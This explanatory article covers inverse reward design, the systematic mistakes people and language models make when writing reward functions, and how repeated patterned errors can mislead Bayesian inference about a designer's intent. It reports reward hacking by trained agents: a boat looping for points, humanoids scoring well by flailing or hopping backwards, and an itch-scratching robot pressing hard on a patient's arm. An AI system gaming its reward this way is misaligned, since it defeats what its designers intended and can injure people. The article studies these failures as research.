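# Inverse reward design when the designer's mistakes are systematic

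## What does inverse reward design assume about the person who writes the reward?

Inverse reward design is a method by which an artificial agent infers what its designer wants from the goal she wrote down for it. The agent treats the written goal only as evidence and keeps a range of guesses about the intention behind it, whereas an ordinary agent pursues the written goal to the letter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to address two familiar failures. The designer may leave something important out of the goal, as King Midas left out his food and his family. Or she may write a goal that the agent can satisfy by a trick, as when a boat in a racing game looped in place to collect points and never won the race.

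Inverse reward design infers the reward a designer meant from the reward she wrote, so it needs a theory of how designers turn one into the other. That theory includes how they make mistakes, and "Inverse Reward Design" (2017) assumes the mistakes are random.

### Rewards, policies and features

An artificial agent's goal usually takes the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent plans for. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state and at every time step. The optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards over the horizon. The definition doesn't specify where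 the reward function comes from, so somebody has to write it.

People seldom score states one by one. They pick features, which are measured properties such as "this cell is grass", and give each feature a weight. In a linear reward function the reward of a trajectory ξ (the whole path the agent takes) is a weighted sum:

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) lists the feature totals along the path and w lists the weights. If a dirt cell has weight −1 and a grass cell −3, a path over six dirt cells and two grass cells has a reward of −12.

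Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the running example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects the terrain to be lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise them and writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. When the robot encounters lava, the perception system, which has never had such an input, produces a meaningless label. The reward for that label is arbitrary, so the robot may well drive into the lava.

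The true reward is what Alice has in mind, including her unstated aversion to lava, and the system never sees it directly. The proxy reward is what she actually wrote, and the training environment is the lava-free setting in which she imagined or tested the robot. In a podcast interview with AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a commercial example. A company that makes household robots fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and hires roboticists, who adjust the incentives until the robots behave well there. The company then sends the robots to real homes. The warehouse is the training environment, and the inference relies on knowing about it, because the roboticists had no reason to think about a reward that would have changed nothing there.

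### The designer model

The system's assumption about how likely each proxy reward is, given a true reward and a training environment, is the designer model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state theirs in words as Assumption 1: the more true reward a proxy's behaviour earns in the training environment, the likelier the designer is to write that proxy. As a formula:

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces there)

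The model includes a prediction of how a robot would behave with each proxy reward that Alice might give it. A path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward, so paths with higher proxy reward are more likely, but any path is possible. Alice is assumed to foresee this behaviour, or to have watched it in tests, and then to score it by her true reward. Because rewards are linear, the score is w* · φ̃, where w* is the vector of true weights and φ̃ is the vector of average feature totals of the paths that the proxy produces.

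The number β is the designer's assumed competence. Suppose one proxy earns a true reward of 10 in the training environment and another earns 9. At β = 0, Alice is equally likely to write either. At β = 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to write the better one, and at β = 5, about 148 times as likely. As β rises, she never becomes perfect, but large mistakes become very unlikely. Hadfield-Menell (2021) calls this a noisily rational choice in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

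Finally, the sign ∝ ("is proportional to") omits a normalizing term that compares Alice's proxy with every other proxy she could have written, so the system must be given those alternatives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up in which the agent also asks the designer questions, lists what the inference takes as given: the proxy, the space of options she chose it from, and the policy each option would produce.

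These assumptions are demanding. Alice knows her true reward, at least implicitly. She picks a proxy from a known list, judging each one by the total true reward of the behaviour it leads to, over the whole path, in an environment that the system also knows. Her only weakness is noise in this choice, and a single number sets its size. Still, the assumptions allow for a more fallible designer than earlier work did. Satinder Singh and colleagues, who first formalised the reward design problem, studied agents of limited ability, for which the best reward to write down may differ from the real objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues moved the limitation from the agent to the designer.

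"Inverse Reward Design" compares its method to the way people understand speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Inverse reward design likewise interprets a reward function by considering the other reward functions the designer could have chosen and the setting for which she chose this one.

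### Working back to the true reward

Inverse reward design applies Bayes' rule to the designer model to infer the true reward from the proxy. The posterior probability of a candidate true reward, given the proxy, is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that a designer with that true reward would have written this proxy.

No path in the training environment touches lava, so the lava total is zero for every proxy that Alice could have written. The weight a candidate gives to lava is therefore multiplied by zero and drops out of the calculation. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior, which reflects that the system has learned nothing about lava. Grass was present in training, and different proxies led the robot over different amounts of it, so Alice's choice of proxy is evidence of how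 much she minds grass.

Written out for a candidate set of weights w, the posterior is

P(w | proxy) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

where Z(w), the normalising constant, adds up exp(β w · φ̃′) over all the proxies she could have written, φ̃′ being the average feature totals that each of them produces. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from winning merely because its numbers are large. Take a candidate that adds 100 to every path. It raises the score of the proxy Alice chose, but it raises the scores of all the alternatives equally, and the division cancels the increase.

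Z(w) is also hard to compute. Each term requires solving a planning problem to work out what a robot would do under that proxy, and there are usually infinitely many possible proxies. Common sampling methods can ignore a posterior's overall constant because it is the same for every candidate true reward, but they can't ignore Z(w), which changes with the candidate. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable. Z(w) is part of the designer model, so its integral runs over proxies. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (2017) objected that it should run over true rewards, which would give the posterior's constant instead. The reviewer raised the paper's score after a clarification.

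Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first replaces the infinite set of proxies with a finite sample. The system solves the planning problem once for each sampled proxy, stores the feature totals, and sums over them. It also adds a term for the optimal behaviour under the candidate, which helped in practice. According to the thesis, this is probably because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher under the candidate than the optimal one.

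The second approximation compares Alice's choice with all possible paths instead of all possible proxies:

P(w | proxy) ∝ [exp(w · φ̃) / ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ]^β × P(w)

The expression in brackets comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It is the probability of one expert demonstration with feature totals φ̃, so raising it to the power β gives the probability of β such demonstrations. The system therefore solves the training environment with the proxy reward, records the average behaviour, and proceeds as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more competent the designer is assumed to be, the higher β is and the more demonstrations the system counts, even though they all come from a single act of design and share any bias it had.

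Both versions depend on the prior as well as on the designer. If no candidate reward is close to the true one, inference can't find it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, where a linear function of those values is unlikely to capture what Alice cares about.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The robot still needs a rule for choosing a plan from the posterior. If it maximises expected reward and the rewards are linear, it chooses the same plan as it would for a single reward with the average weights, so its uncertainty about the weights has no effect on the plan. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that, given what the robot knows, the unknown terrain could just as well be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. When good possibilities like this are averaged with the bad ones, the terrain looks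 harmless.

The 2017 method therefore plans for the worst case. The system draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the path whose lowest reward under any of them is highest:

best path = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ)

Suppose the samples all assign −1 to a dirt cell but assign +10, 0 and −10 to a lava cell. A short route crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses nine dirt cells. The short route scores −4 on average and the detour −9, so an agent that maximises expected reward goes through the lava. A cautious agent that maximises worst-case reward takes the detour, because the short route could score −14.

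Two details of the worst-case planning matter more than they seem to. The first is whether the system takes the minimum over the sampled rewards once for a whole path or separately at each step. Separate minima worked much better in the tests, probably because a single sample then needs to give a low reward to only one type of terrain, whereas a minimum over the whole path needs one sample that gives low rewards to all of them together. The second detail is a reference point. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the inference leaves that constant undetermined, and worst-case comparisons between sampled rewards can then depend on arbitrary constants. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" for this reason and that he took a long time to find out why. The solution is to pick some behaviour to which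 all the sampled rewards must give the same value. That choice also determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. It tends to stay put if the reference is the starting state, and tries to reproduce the average behaviour from training if that is the reference. The training reference did best in Lavaland, where the test maps resembled the training maps.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The caution also depends on the posterior being wide in the right places, and whether it is wide there when the designer is biased is a separate problem.

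### The Lavaland experiment

Lavaland is a grid on which the robot moves in four directions over target, grass, dirt and lava cells. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiment compared an agent that took the proxy literally with agents that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning, each using one of the two approximations. It measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

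In the simpler half of the experiment, the robot had a ready-made feature for each kind of terrain, and the experimenters drew the proxy reward at random. One condition tested side effects by leaving lava out of training. Another tested reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed in training but disagreed about lava on the test maps, where one sensor read it as the target and the other as grass. An agent that took the proxy reward literally could head for the lava. The inferring agent had no evidence about which sensor Alice meant to rely on, so worst-case planning led it to the cells that both sensors marked as the target.

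The harder half of the experiments removed the lava feature. The robot instead saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's hidden terrain type. The intended proxy values were +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with no value for lava. In one version, the experimenters took 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear function from the numbers to those values. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attached the values to the labels.

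The inferring agents entered lava less often than the literal agent in the side-effect condition, and they were misled less often by the false target. The results were similar with raw observations, even though nobody had built a lava detector. Weights that would implicitly penalize lava fitted Alice's proxy as well as the weights she wrote, so some of the samples contained them. The classifier version was considerably harder for every method, because a classifier with only three labels must assign one of them to lava, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell on a map "target".

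The experiment shows that the inference can detect what a training environment left untested. It provides little evidence about the assumptions made about the designer, because no designer took part. The proxy rewards came from a random draw or a fixed recipe, and the training maps never contained lava, so Alice could overlook it there without harm. One NIPS reviewer called the test problems toys and asked for a real-world problem in which a human supplies the reward.

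### Random and systematic error

The formula allows Alice to make any mistake, but mistakes that lose more true reward in the training environment are less likely. Nothing else affects a mistake's probability, so two proxies that lose the same amount are equally likely, even if one comes from caring too much about grass and the other from caring too little. The model therefore leaves out any tendency Alice has to err in a particular direction.

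A random error varies from one design to the next, and the designer model allows for it. For example, Alice might set the grass penalty slightly too high on Monday and slightly too low on Tuesday. A systematic error recurs in the same direction, and the designer model does not represent it. Alice might always score states by how good they look at the moment, regardless of what they lead to later. The designer model is misspecified when it differs in this way from the process that produced the proxy.

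Forgetting lava when the training maps contain none is not a systematic error in this sense, because the designer model accounts for such omissions. If the training maps had contained lava and Alice had still left it out of the reward, the robot's driving across it would have counted, under the same formula, as behaviour she found acceptable.

The distinction matters because people do err in patterns. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, cites a large literature showing this and argues that assuming noisy rationality cannot correct for it. Its example is a graduate student who may have underestimated how long something would take. If someone is always late, a model that treats their choices as noise around the best one describes them poorly.

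Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion that they use "one relatively simple error model", which makes implicit assumptions about the errors, for instance that they are independent and identically distributed. Under that assumption, each mistake comes from the same distribution and doesn't depend on the others. They planned to study models with systematic bias and to evaluate them on human subjects.

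Nobody appears to have published that work for inverse reward design itself. Its direct successors kept the 2017 model of the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* still assumes she is approximately optimal. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes her job easier by letting her write a separate proxy for each of several environments, then combines the proxies with the same formula and the same β. It also explicitly assumes that the proxies are independent of one another given the true reward, and a designer who forgets the same thing in every environment violates that assumption. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that one would want a "richer cognitive model of reward design and how reward design could go wrong perhaps".

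Researchers have since studied systematic mistakes in related problems, and some have watched experts write rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) uses simulated biases and real human data, but its system learns from behaviour rather than from a written reward. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025), Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues study users who leave out steps they believe to be unavoidable. For example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum but doesn't mention the landmarks she wants to pass, because she doesn't know that the city has a metro and assumes every route will pass them. They propose asking the user about such steps. *RDA* (2026) extends the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues by taking an instruction, such as a text or a video, as input. The problem is defined by a score for how well the behaviour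 matches the instruction, with no term for the designer's mistakes.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes the assumption that there is one true reward to recover. If the designer is wrong about what the robot can do or how the task works, there may be no single reward function that meets her expectations both in the world as she imagines it and in the real world. The paper concludes that this rules out inverse reward design, which looks for one reward that fits both. The objection applies only when the designer has such false beliefs. A single true reward still exists for Alice, who was right about grass and dirt but had never thought of lava.

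## What mistakes do people and language models make when they write rewards?

No designer took part in the Lavaland experiment, so evidence about designers' mistakes has to come from elsewhere. The closest evidence is in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023). They watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning (where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward) write reward functions for a very small task. Sixteen submitted one that failed to describe the task.

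### Thirty experts and four numbers

The task, Hungry Thirsty, is a version of one that Singh and colleagues devised. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

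A reward function here consists of four numbers, the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The goal can be written as [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives one point for every step without hunger. All the available learning algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of the participants instead used reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide the learner towards the goal, such as a bonus for quenching thirst.

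The participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. They had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. Each had to train at least three agents and then submit the best combination, with a $10 bonus for the ten best submissions. The food and water moved to new random corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every layout. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4×4 grid.

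Booth and colleagues then checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, a planning method that computes a nearly optimal policy directly. A reward was valid for a layout if its policy spent as many steps without hunger as the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners. The check used each participant's own discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, so some of the failures may come from a discount factor that was too low and not from the reward's four numbers.

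Participant P25 submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], reasoning that it is best to be fed and not thirsty, worst to be hungry and thirsty, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. This ranking of situations makes sense, since an agent that isn't thirsty can at least eat. But the optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

This happens because the agent adds up the rewards. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the 4×4 grid. An agent that reaches the food without becoming thirsty earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way. It then eats for about ten steps before thirst returns, earning about 9 − 0.35 = 8.65. It loses 9 on the walk back, when it is hungry and thirsty. The trip earns about 2.35 over 28 steps, while 28 steps of drinking earn about 8.4. Most trips earn less than this, because the agent has only a 39% chance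 of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. The gap narrows when the walk is shorter, but Booth and colleagues give endless drinking as the optimal policy without limiting the claim to layouts where the food and water are far apart.

P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], fails only when food and water are far apart. When they are three steps apart, over 16 steps a successful trip earns about 10.85 and drinking earns 8, so the agent goes to eat. When they are nine steps apart, over 28 steps the trip earns about 13.55 and drinking earns 14, so the agent stays at the water. P23 had remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", and that a negative reward for being hungry and thirsty made it worse, because the agent would rather collect reward at the water than look for food. The submitted reward has both features.

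Booth and colleagues coded the transcripts and found that 83% of participants, like P25, ranked the states by how good each one is at the moment, while 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. They call the first habit myopic, and they conclude from the transcripts that failing to consider how rewards add up was the main cause of invalid rewards. But if 25 participants ranked states myopically and only 16 wrote invalid rewards, at least nine of the 25 still wrote valid ones.

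People with no training in the field have the same habit. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, studied agents that learn from rewards a human trainer gives by hand while watching, and Booth and colleagues cite it as evidence that such trainers are myopic too. An earlier paper by Knox and Stone, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describes a "positive circuits" problem. Trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward, so an agent that gives future reward nearly full weight can earn more by going round in a circle than by finishing the task, because finishing ends the rewards. P25's agent at the water is in much the same position. An agent that gives most weight to the next reward has less to gain from circling, so the harm depends on how the agent weighs rewards as well as on the rewards themselves.

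### Which errors the designer model allows for

Inverse reward design is meant for rewards that work where the designer tested them and fail elsewhere. If P23 only had adjacent corners in mind, P23's reward is one of these. It produces the right behaviour in the training environment but fails in a layout that P23 didn't consider, just as Alice's reward failed when there was lava. Booth and colleagues cite this pattern as support for treating a written reward as an observation about the designer's intention.

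Their result supports that view of rewards, but they did not run the inference on the participants' rewards, so it is unclear whether the method would have recovered the goal. The training environment is also hard to define, because the participants knew that the layout would vary and that the reward had to work for every layout. If a system treats all 12 layouts as the training environment, P23's failure falls inside it. The same four numbers could therefore be a tolerable oversight or a serious misjudgement, depending on what the system believes P23 had considered.

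A reward whose optimal behaviour is wrong even in the training environment conflicts with Assumption 1, that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the more true reward its behaviour earns there. P25's agent never eats, so it earns no true reward. If a sound reward would keep the agent fed for 40 of the 200 steps, the designer model with β = 1 makes the sound reward more than 10¹⁷ times as likely as P25's. The model therefore gives such a choice almost no probability, but five of the 30 experts wrote a reward that failed even in the easiest layout.

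A smaller β would make such failures less surprising, but it can't make errors in one direction more likely than errors in another, and the mistakes in the study seem to share a cause. P20, P23 and P25 all gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which attracts the agent to the water, although P28 considered −0.25 for the same state. An agent that accounted for myopic reward writing could expect this kind of mistake. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest that future work should study the "systemic errors" people make in designing rewards and build ways to infer what people intended despite those errors, possibly based on inverse reward design.

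### How a bad reward passes its tests

An expert can test a reward several times and still submit one that makes the agent drink for ever, because the expert watches a partly trained agent, whose behaviour can be very different from the optimal policy.

Participants in the study by Booth and colleagues had little time to discover mistakes in their rewards. One training run took between 3 and 11 minutes with the more advanced algorithms, and participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. An agent that has only begun to learn from P25's reward may still wander to the food now and then, which looks like progress, but with more training it would learn to stay at the water. The hard case, with food and water in opposite corners, occurs in four of the 12 layouts, so someone who trains three agents has about a 30% chance of never seeing it.

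Test results also depend on the learning algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience changes what the agent has learned, and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with agreement between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme example. A designer who tested it with a discount factor of 0.8 would have thought it a good reward, because agents spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger per training run across 1,000 repeated trials. With a discount factor of 0.99, they spent only about 5,000 to 20,000.

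The human participants made the same mistake. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid at least in the easiest layout. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant P20, for example, rejected [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] in favor of [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With one standard algorithm, the rejected reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger over the training run, and the final one led to 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. Their criterion is fairly generous, since a participant counted as overfitting if any earlier reward did much better with any of the three algorithms, and they excluded the algorithm the participant had used. The result still shows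 that the final choice often suited only the conditions of the test.

This weakens the inference even if the designer is not myopic. When the system calculates how good a proxy looked to its designer, it uses the behaviour that a planner would produce from that proxy. But the designer judged what a particular algorithm had learned by the time she stopped it. She may have judged that behaviour carefully and still have picked a proxy with a terrible optimal policy. Shaping is then a reasonable choice, because it improves the behaviour she can observe within the hour.

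Reading a reward carefully does not replace testing it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of Hungry Thirsty rewards based on those from the earlier study, including some that ranked states myopically. The practitioners first saw an expert's ranking of 12 sample runs, then had to pick the reward that matched the expert's preferences. With only the rewards and the ranking, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, and three made no mistakes. Showing them a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking raised the average to 93%. The group is small and the task is the same gridworld, but the result suggests that a colleague who reviewed P25's numbers could easily have approved them.

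### Rewards for autonomous driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them closely, usually by writing to the researchers. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping, which here meant rewarding the car for habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

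For nine of the ten papers, Knox and colleagues could estimate the total reward a car would get for staying parked and for driving well until it crashed halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher total to the drive that ended in a crash, probably because small rewards for progress add up over half a journey and outweigh a single penalty. A designer can miss this if she compares the penalty with the reward for one step.

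The two rewards that scored staying parked higher failed a finer test, which measures how often a car can crash before driving scores no better than staying parked. Muslimani and colleagues use a toy reward in which a successful trip is worth 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Driving and staying parked then score equally when one trip in six ends in a crash, because five successes offset the crash. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for each of the nine rewards, in kilometres per collision, and compared it with rough estimates for American drivers. Even the strictest reward would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which the standards of real roads don't apply.

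One argument for mild crash penalties is that large ones can stop a beginner from learning to drive. If it loses a lot of reward in every crash, it may learn to stay still, which is the better choice given how badly it drives, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. A designer who keeps the penalty low to help the learner isn't confused about crashes. She misstates her goal on purpose, and the designer model in inverse reward design leaves out this motive.

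All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car's behaviour satisfied them. This is the usual method elsewhere too. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had used it for their latest reward. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they think testing had probably removed them. An undue tolerance for crashes is harder to notice, because a car crashes anyway while it is learning. Most of the papers with shaped rewards that they examined closely also compared trained cars by measures other than total reward, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions come from poor learning or from a reward that favours them. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train the final car for longer than the test cars. If so, the final car keeps optimising the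 reward beyond the amount of training that the designers checked.

The problem has not received much attention since. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers autonomous driving, still finds that researchers put too little emphasis on reward design.

### Language models as reward writers

Language models now also write reward functions. The model typically gets a task description and some information about the simulator, often its source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one. The system then selects the best reward function, asks the model to improve it, and repeats the cycle. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and the Anthropic Fellows Program, introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing such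 methods. The paper uses "IRD" to mean iterative reward design, which differs from inverse reward design because it searches for a reward that trains good policies and does not infer what the writer of a reward meant.

The researchers compared eight methods on simulated robot tasks, and Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Two people watched videos of the trained policies and rated them for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). In two of the tasks, taken from HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid robot has to walk or crawl. Of the 67 policies learned for these two tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which is the reward function that comes with the task. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed their limbs as they moved.

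This is weaker evidence against model-written rewards than it first appears. The only two raters co-wrote the paper and knew the study's purpose, though not which method had produced each video. Unnatural movement was not limited to the high scorers, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible. The researchers also picked the videos to cover a range of scores, so nine in 67 is not a failure rate.

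More importantly, the nine policies reveal a fault in the reference rewards. For walking, the reference reward multiplies scores for upright posture, forward speed and low effort, but none of these scores describes a walking gait. To check that the learning algorithm hadn't just stumbled on a strange solution, the researchers programmed two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. Claude Opus 5 never saw the reference rewards, but most of the methods used them to decide which of its rewards to keep, so the selection favoured whatever the benchmark's designers had failed to exclude. On another benchmark, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

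In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared rewards written by people and by a model more directly. They tested their method, RDA, against the benchmarks' hand-written rewards and against Eureka, an earlier method that revises rewards using only numerical results. GPT-5 wrote the rewards for both RDA and Eureka. In one HumanoidBench task, the robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package there. An early RDA reward led it to lean on the package and push with its torso, because the reward for forward motion outweighed the reward for touching the package with both hands. That policy succeeded every time but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. In RDA, a model watches videos of the robot and reports what went wrong, and after further revisions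 the score rose to 0.68.

The hand-written rewards did worse. Over four HumanoidBench tasks, they scored 0.25 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.70 for RDA, and the robots trained on them succeeded only 8% of the time. Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores, and the BIRD study gives some reason for caution about them. Its model judge was furthest from the benchmark scores on the policies that scored highest. People's ratings of completion agreed closely with the benchmark scores on simple robot-arm tasks, but only weakly on HumanoidBench and patient-care tasks. A video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm. So a reward written by a model, like P25's, can survive testing because the tester can't see what is wrong.

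If the true reward is what the person who gave the instruction wanted, Eureka's reward for the package task has the same kind of fault as P25's, because the robot threw the package even in the training environment. But the mistake came about differently. Eureka trains policies on many candidate rewards and keeps the reward whose policy gets the best task score. Under Assumption 1, a competent designer does nearly the same, but with the true reward in place of the score. Inferring a person's wishes from Eureka's choice would therefore mostly recover the score.

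It is harder to tell from these experiments whether language models have recurring faults of their own, as people have myopia. A model's first draft may matter a lot. The BIRD researchers measured how far the best reward of each round was from the reference reward, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards have the same optimal policies and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks, the model-written rewards averaged between 0.2 and 0.3, and five rounds of revision brought them no closer. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. The researchers think later rounds mainly adjust the weights of existing terms. If so, a term missing from the first draft may stay missing. However, distance from a flawed reference reward isn't necessarily an error.

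In both studies, robots reached the goal in a way that nobody had asked for. Language models may tend to write rewards that cover the outcome of a task but not how the robot achieves it, or the problem could come from selecting rewards by a score that only measures the outcome. The results cannot separate these explanations because the BIRD researchers did not vary the model that wrote the rewards, and Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 for both automated methods.

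## Why does more evidence correct random mistakes but reinforce patterned ones?

A system that uses inverse reward design multiplies its odds by one factor for each reward function the designer writes. If her mistakes are as rare and random as the designer model assumes, her good designs outweigh them. But if she makes the same mistake every time, every factor favors the same wrong goal, and the system grows more confident in it. An example with two goals can show both cases and how often she can repeat a mistake before more evidence makes the answer worse.

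### Two goals and two proxies

The example simplifies the Hungry Thirsty task and uses made-up numbers. The system considers two possible goals. Goal A is the share of time the agent is fed, and goal B is the share of time it isn't thirsty. The designer can write one of two proxies. Proxy F ("feed") makes the agent alternate between food and water. Proxy D ("drink") makes it drink forever, as participant P25's reward did.

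| | F: alternate | D: drink for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Score under goal A (share of time fed) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Score under goal B (share of time not thirsty) | 0.6 | 1 |

The designer wants A. The designer model makes each proxy's probability proportional to exp(β × its score), so with β = 5 the probabilities of D are

P(D | A) = exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(3)] = 1 / 21.1 = 0.047

P(D | B) = exp(5) / [exp(5) + exp(3)] = 148.4 / 168.5 = 0.881

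A single D therefore favours the wrong goal by about 18.6 to 1. F has probability 0.953 under A and 0.119 under B, so a single F favours the right goal by about 8 to 1. D is the stronger evidence because it would be the larger mistake. Someone who wanted A would lose 0.6 by writing D, while someone who wanted B would lose 0.4 by writing F.

### A designer who repeats her mistake

Suppose the system starts with odds of 9 to 1 for A. The designer is myopic and writes D, which shifts the odds to about 2 to 1 for B. She repeats the mistake in her next design, and the odds for B rise to about 38 to 1. After a third D, they are about 712 to 1.

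The designer model treats any mistakes in the three designs as independent. Under that assumption, someone who wanted A would write D three times in a row about once in 9,400 attempts, while someone who wanted B would do so in 68% of attempts. But if a myopic designer writes D whichever goal she has, the three designs are evidence of her habit and not of her goal. A system with the right designer model would have kept its odds at 9 to 1.

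Now take a designer who also wants A but errs as the model assumes. She writes D in 4.7% of her designs. If her first three are F, F and D, the two good designs multiply the odds for A by 64 and the bad one divides them by 18.6, which leaves about 31 to 1 for A. Her average over many designs is easier to work out with logarithms, because the logarithms of the factors add up. The unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. An F gives ln 8.0 = 2.08 nats for A, and a D gives ln 18.6 = 2.92 nats for B. On average each design gives

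0.953 × 2.08 − 0.047 × 2.92 = 1.84 nats for A

which multiplies the odds for A by about 6. Her mistakes still count against the right goal at full strength, but there are too few of them to matter for long.

### The threshold

Most designers presumably fall somewhere between these two. Let q be the share of designs in which she writes D. The average evidence for B per design is then

q × 2.92 − (1 − q) × 2.08

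which is zero at q = 2.08 / 5 = 0.416. If she writes D in less than 41.6% of her designs, the posterior converges on A. If she writes it more often than that, the posterior converges on B, and a larger number of designs only gets it there more surely.

The evidence can therefore still favor A when the designer errs more often than the model assumes. A designer who writes D 20% of the time errs about four times as often as assumed, yet each design still adds 1.08 nats for A on average. If the designer writes D half the time, each design instead adds an average of 0.42 nats for B. At that rate, the evidence cancels the initial odds of 9 to 1 after about five designs.

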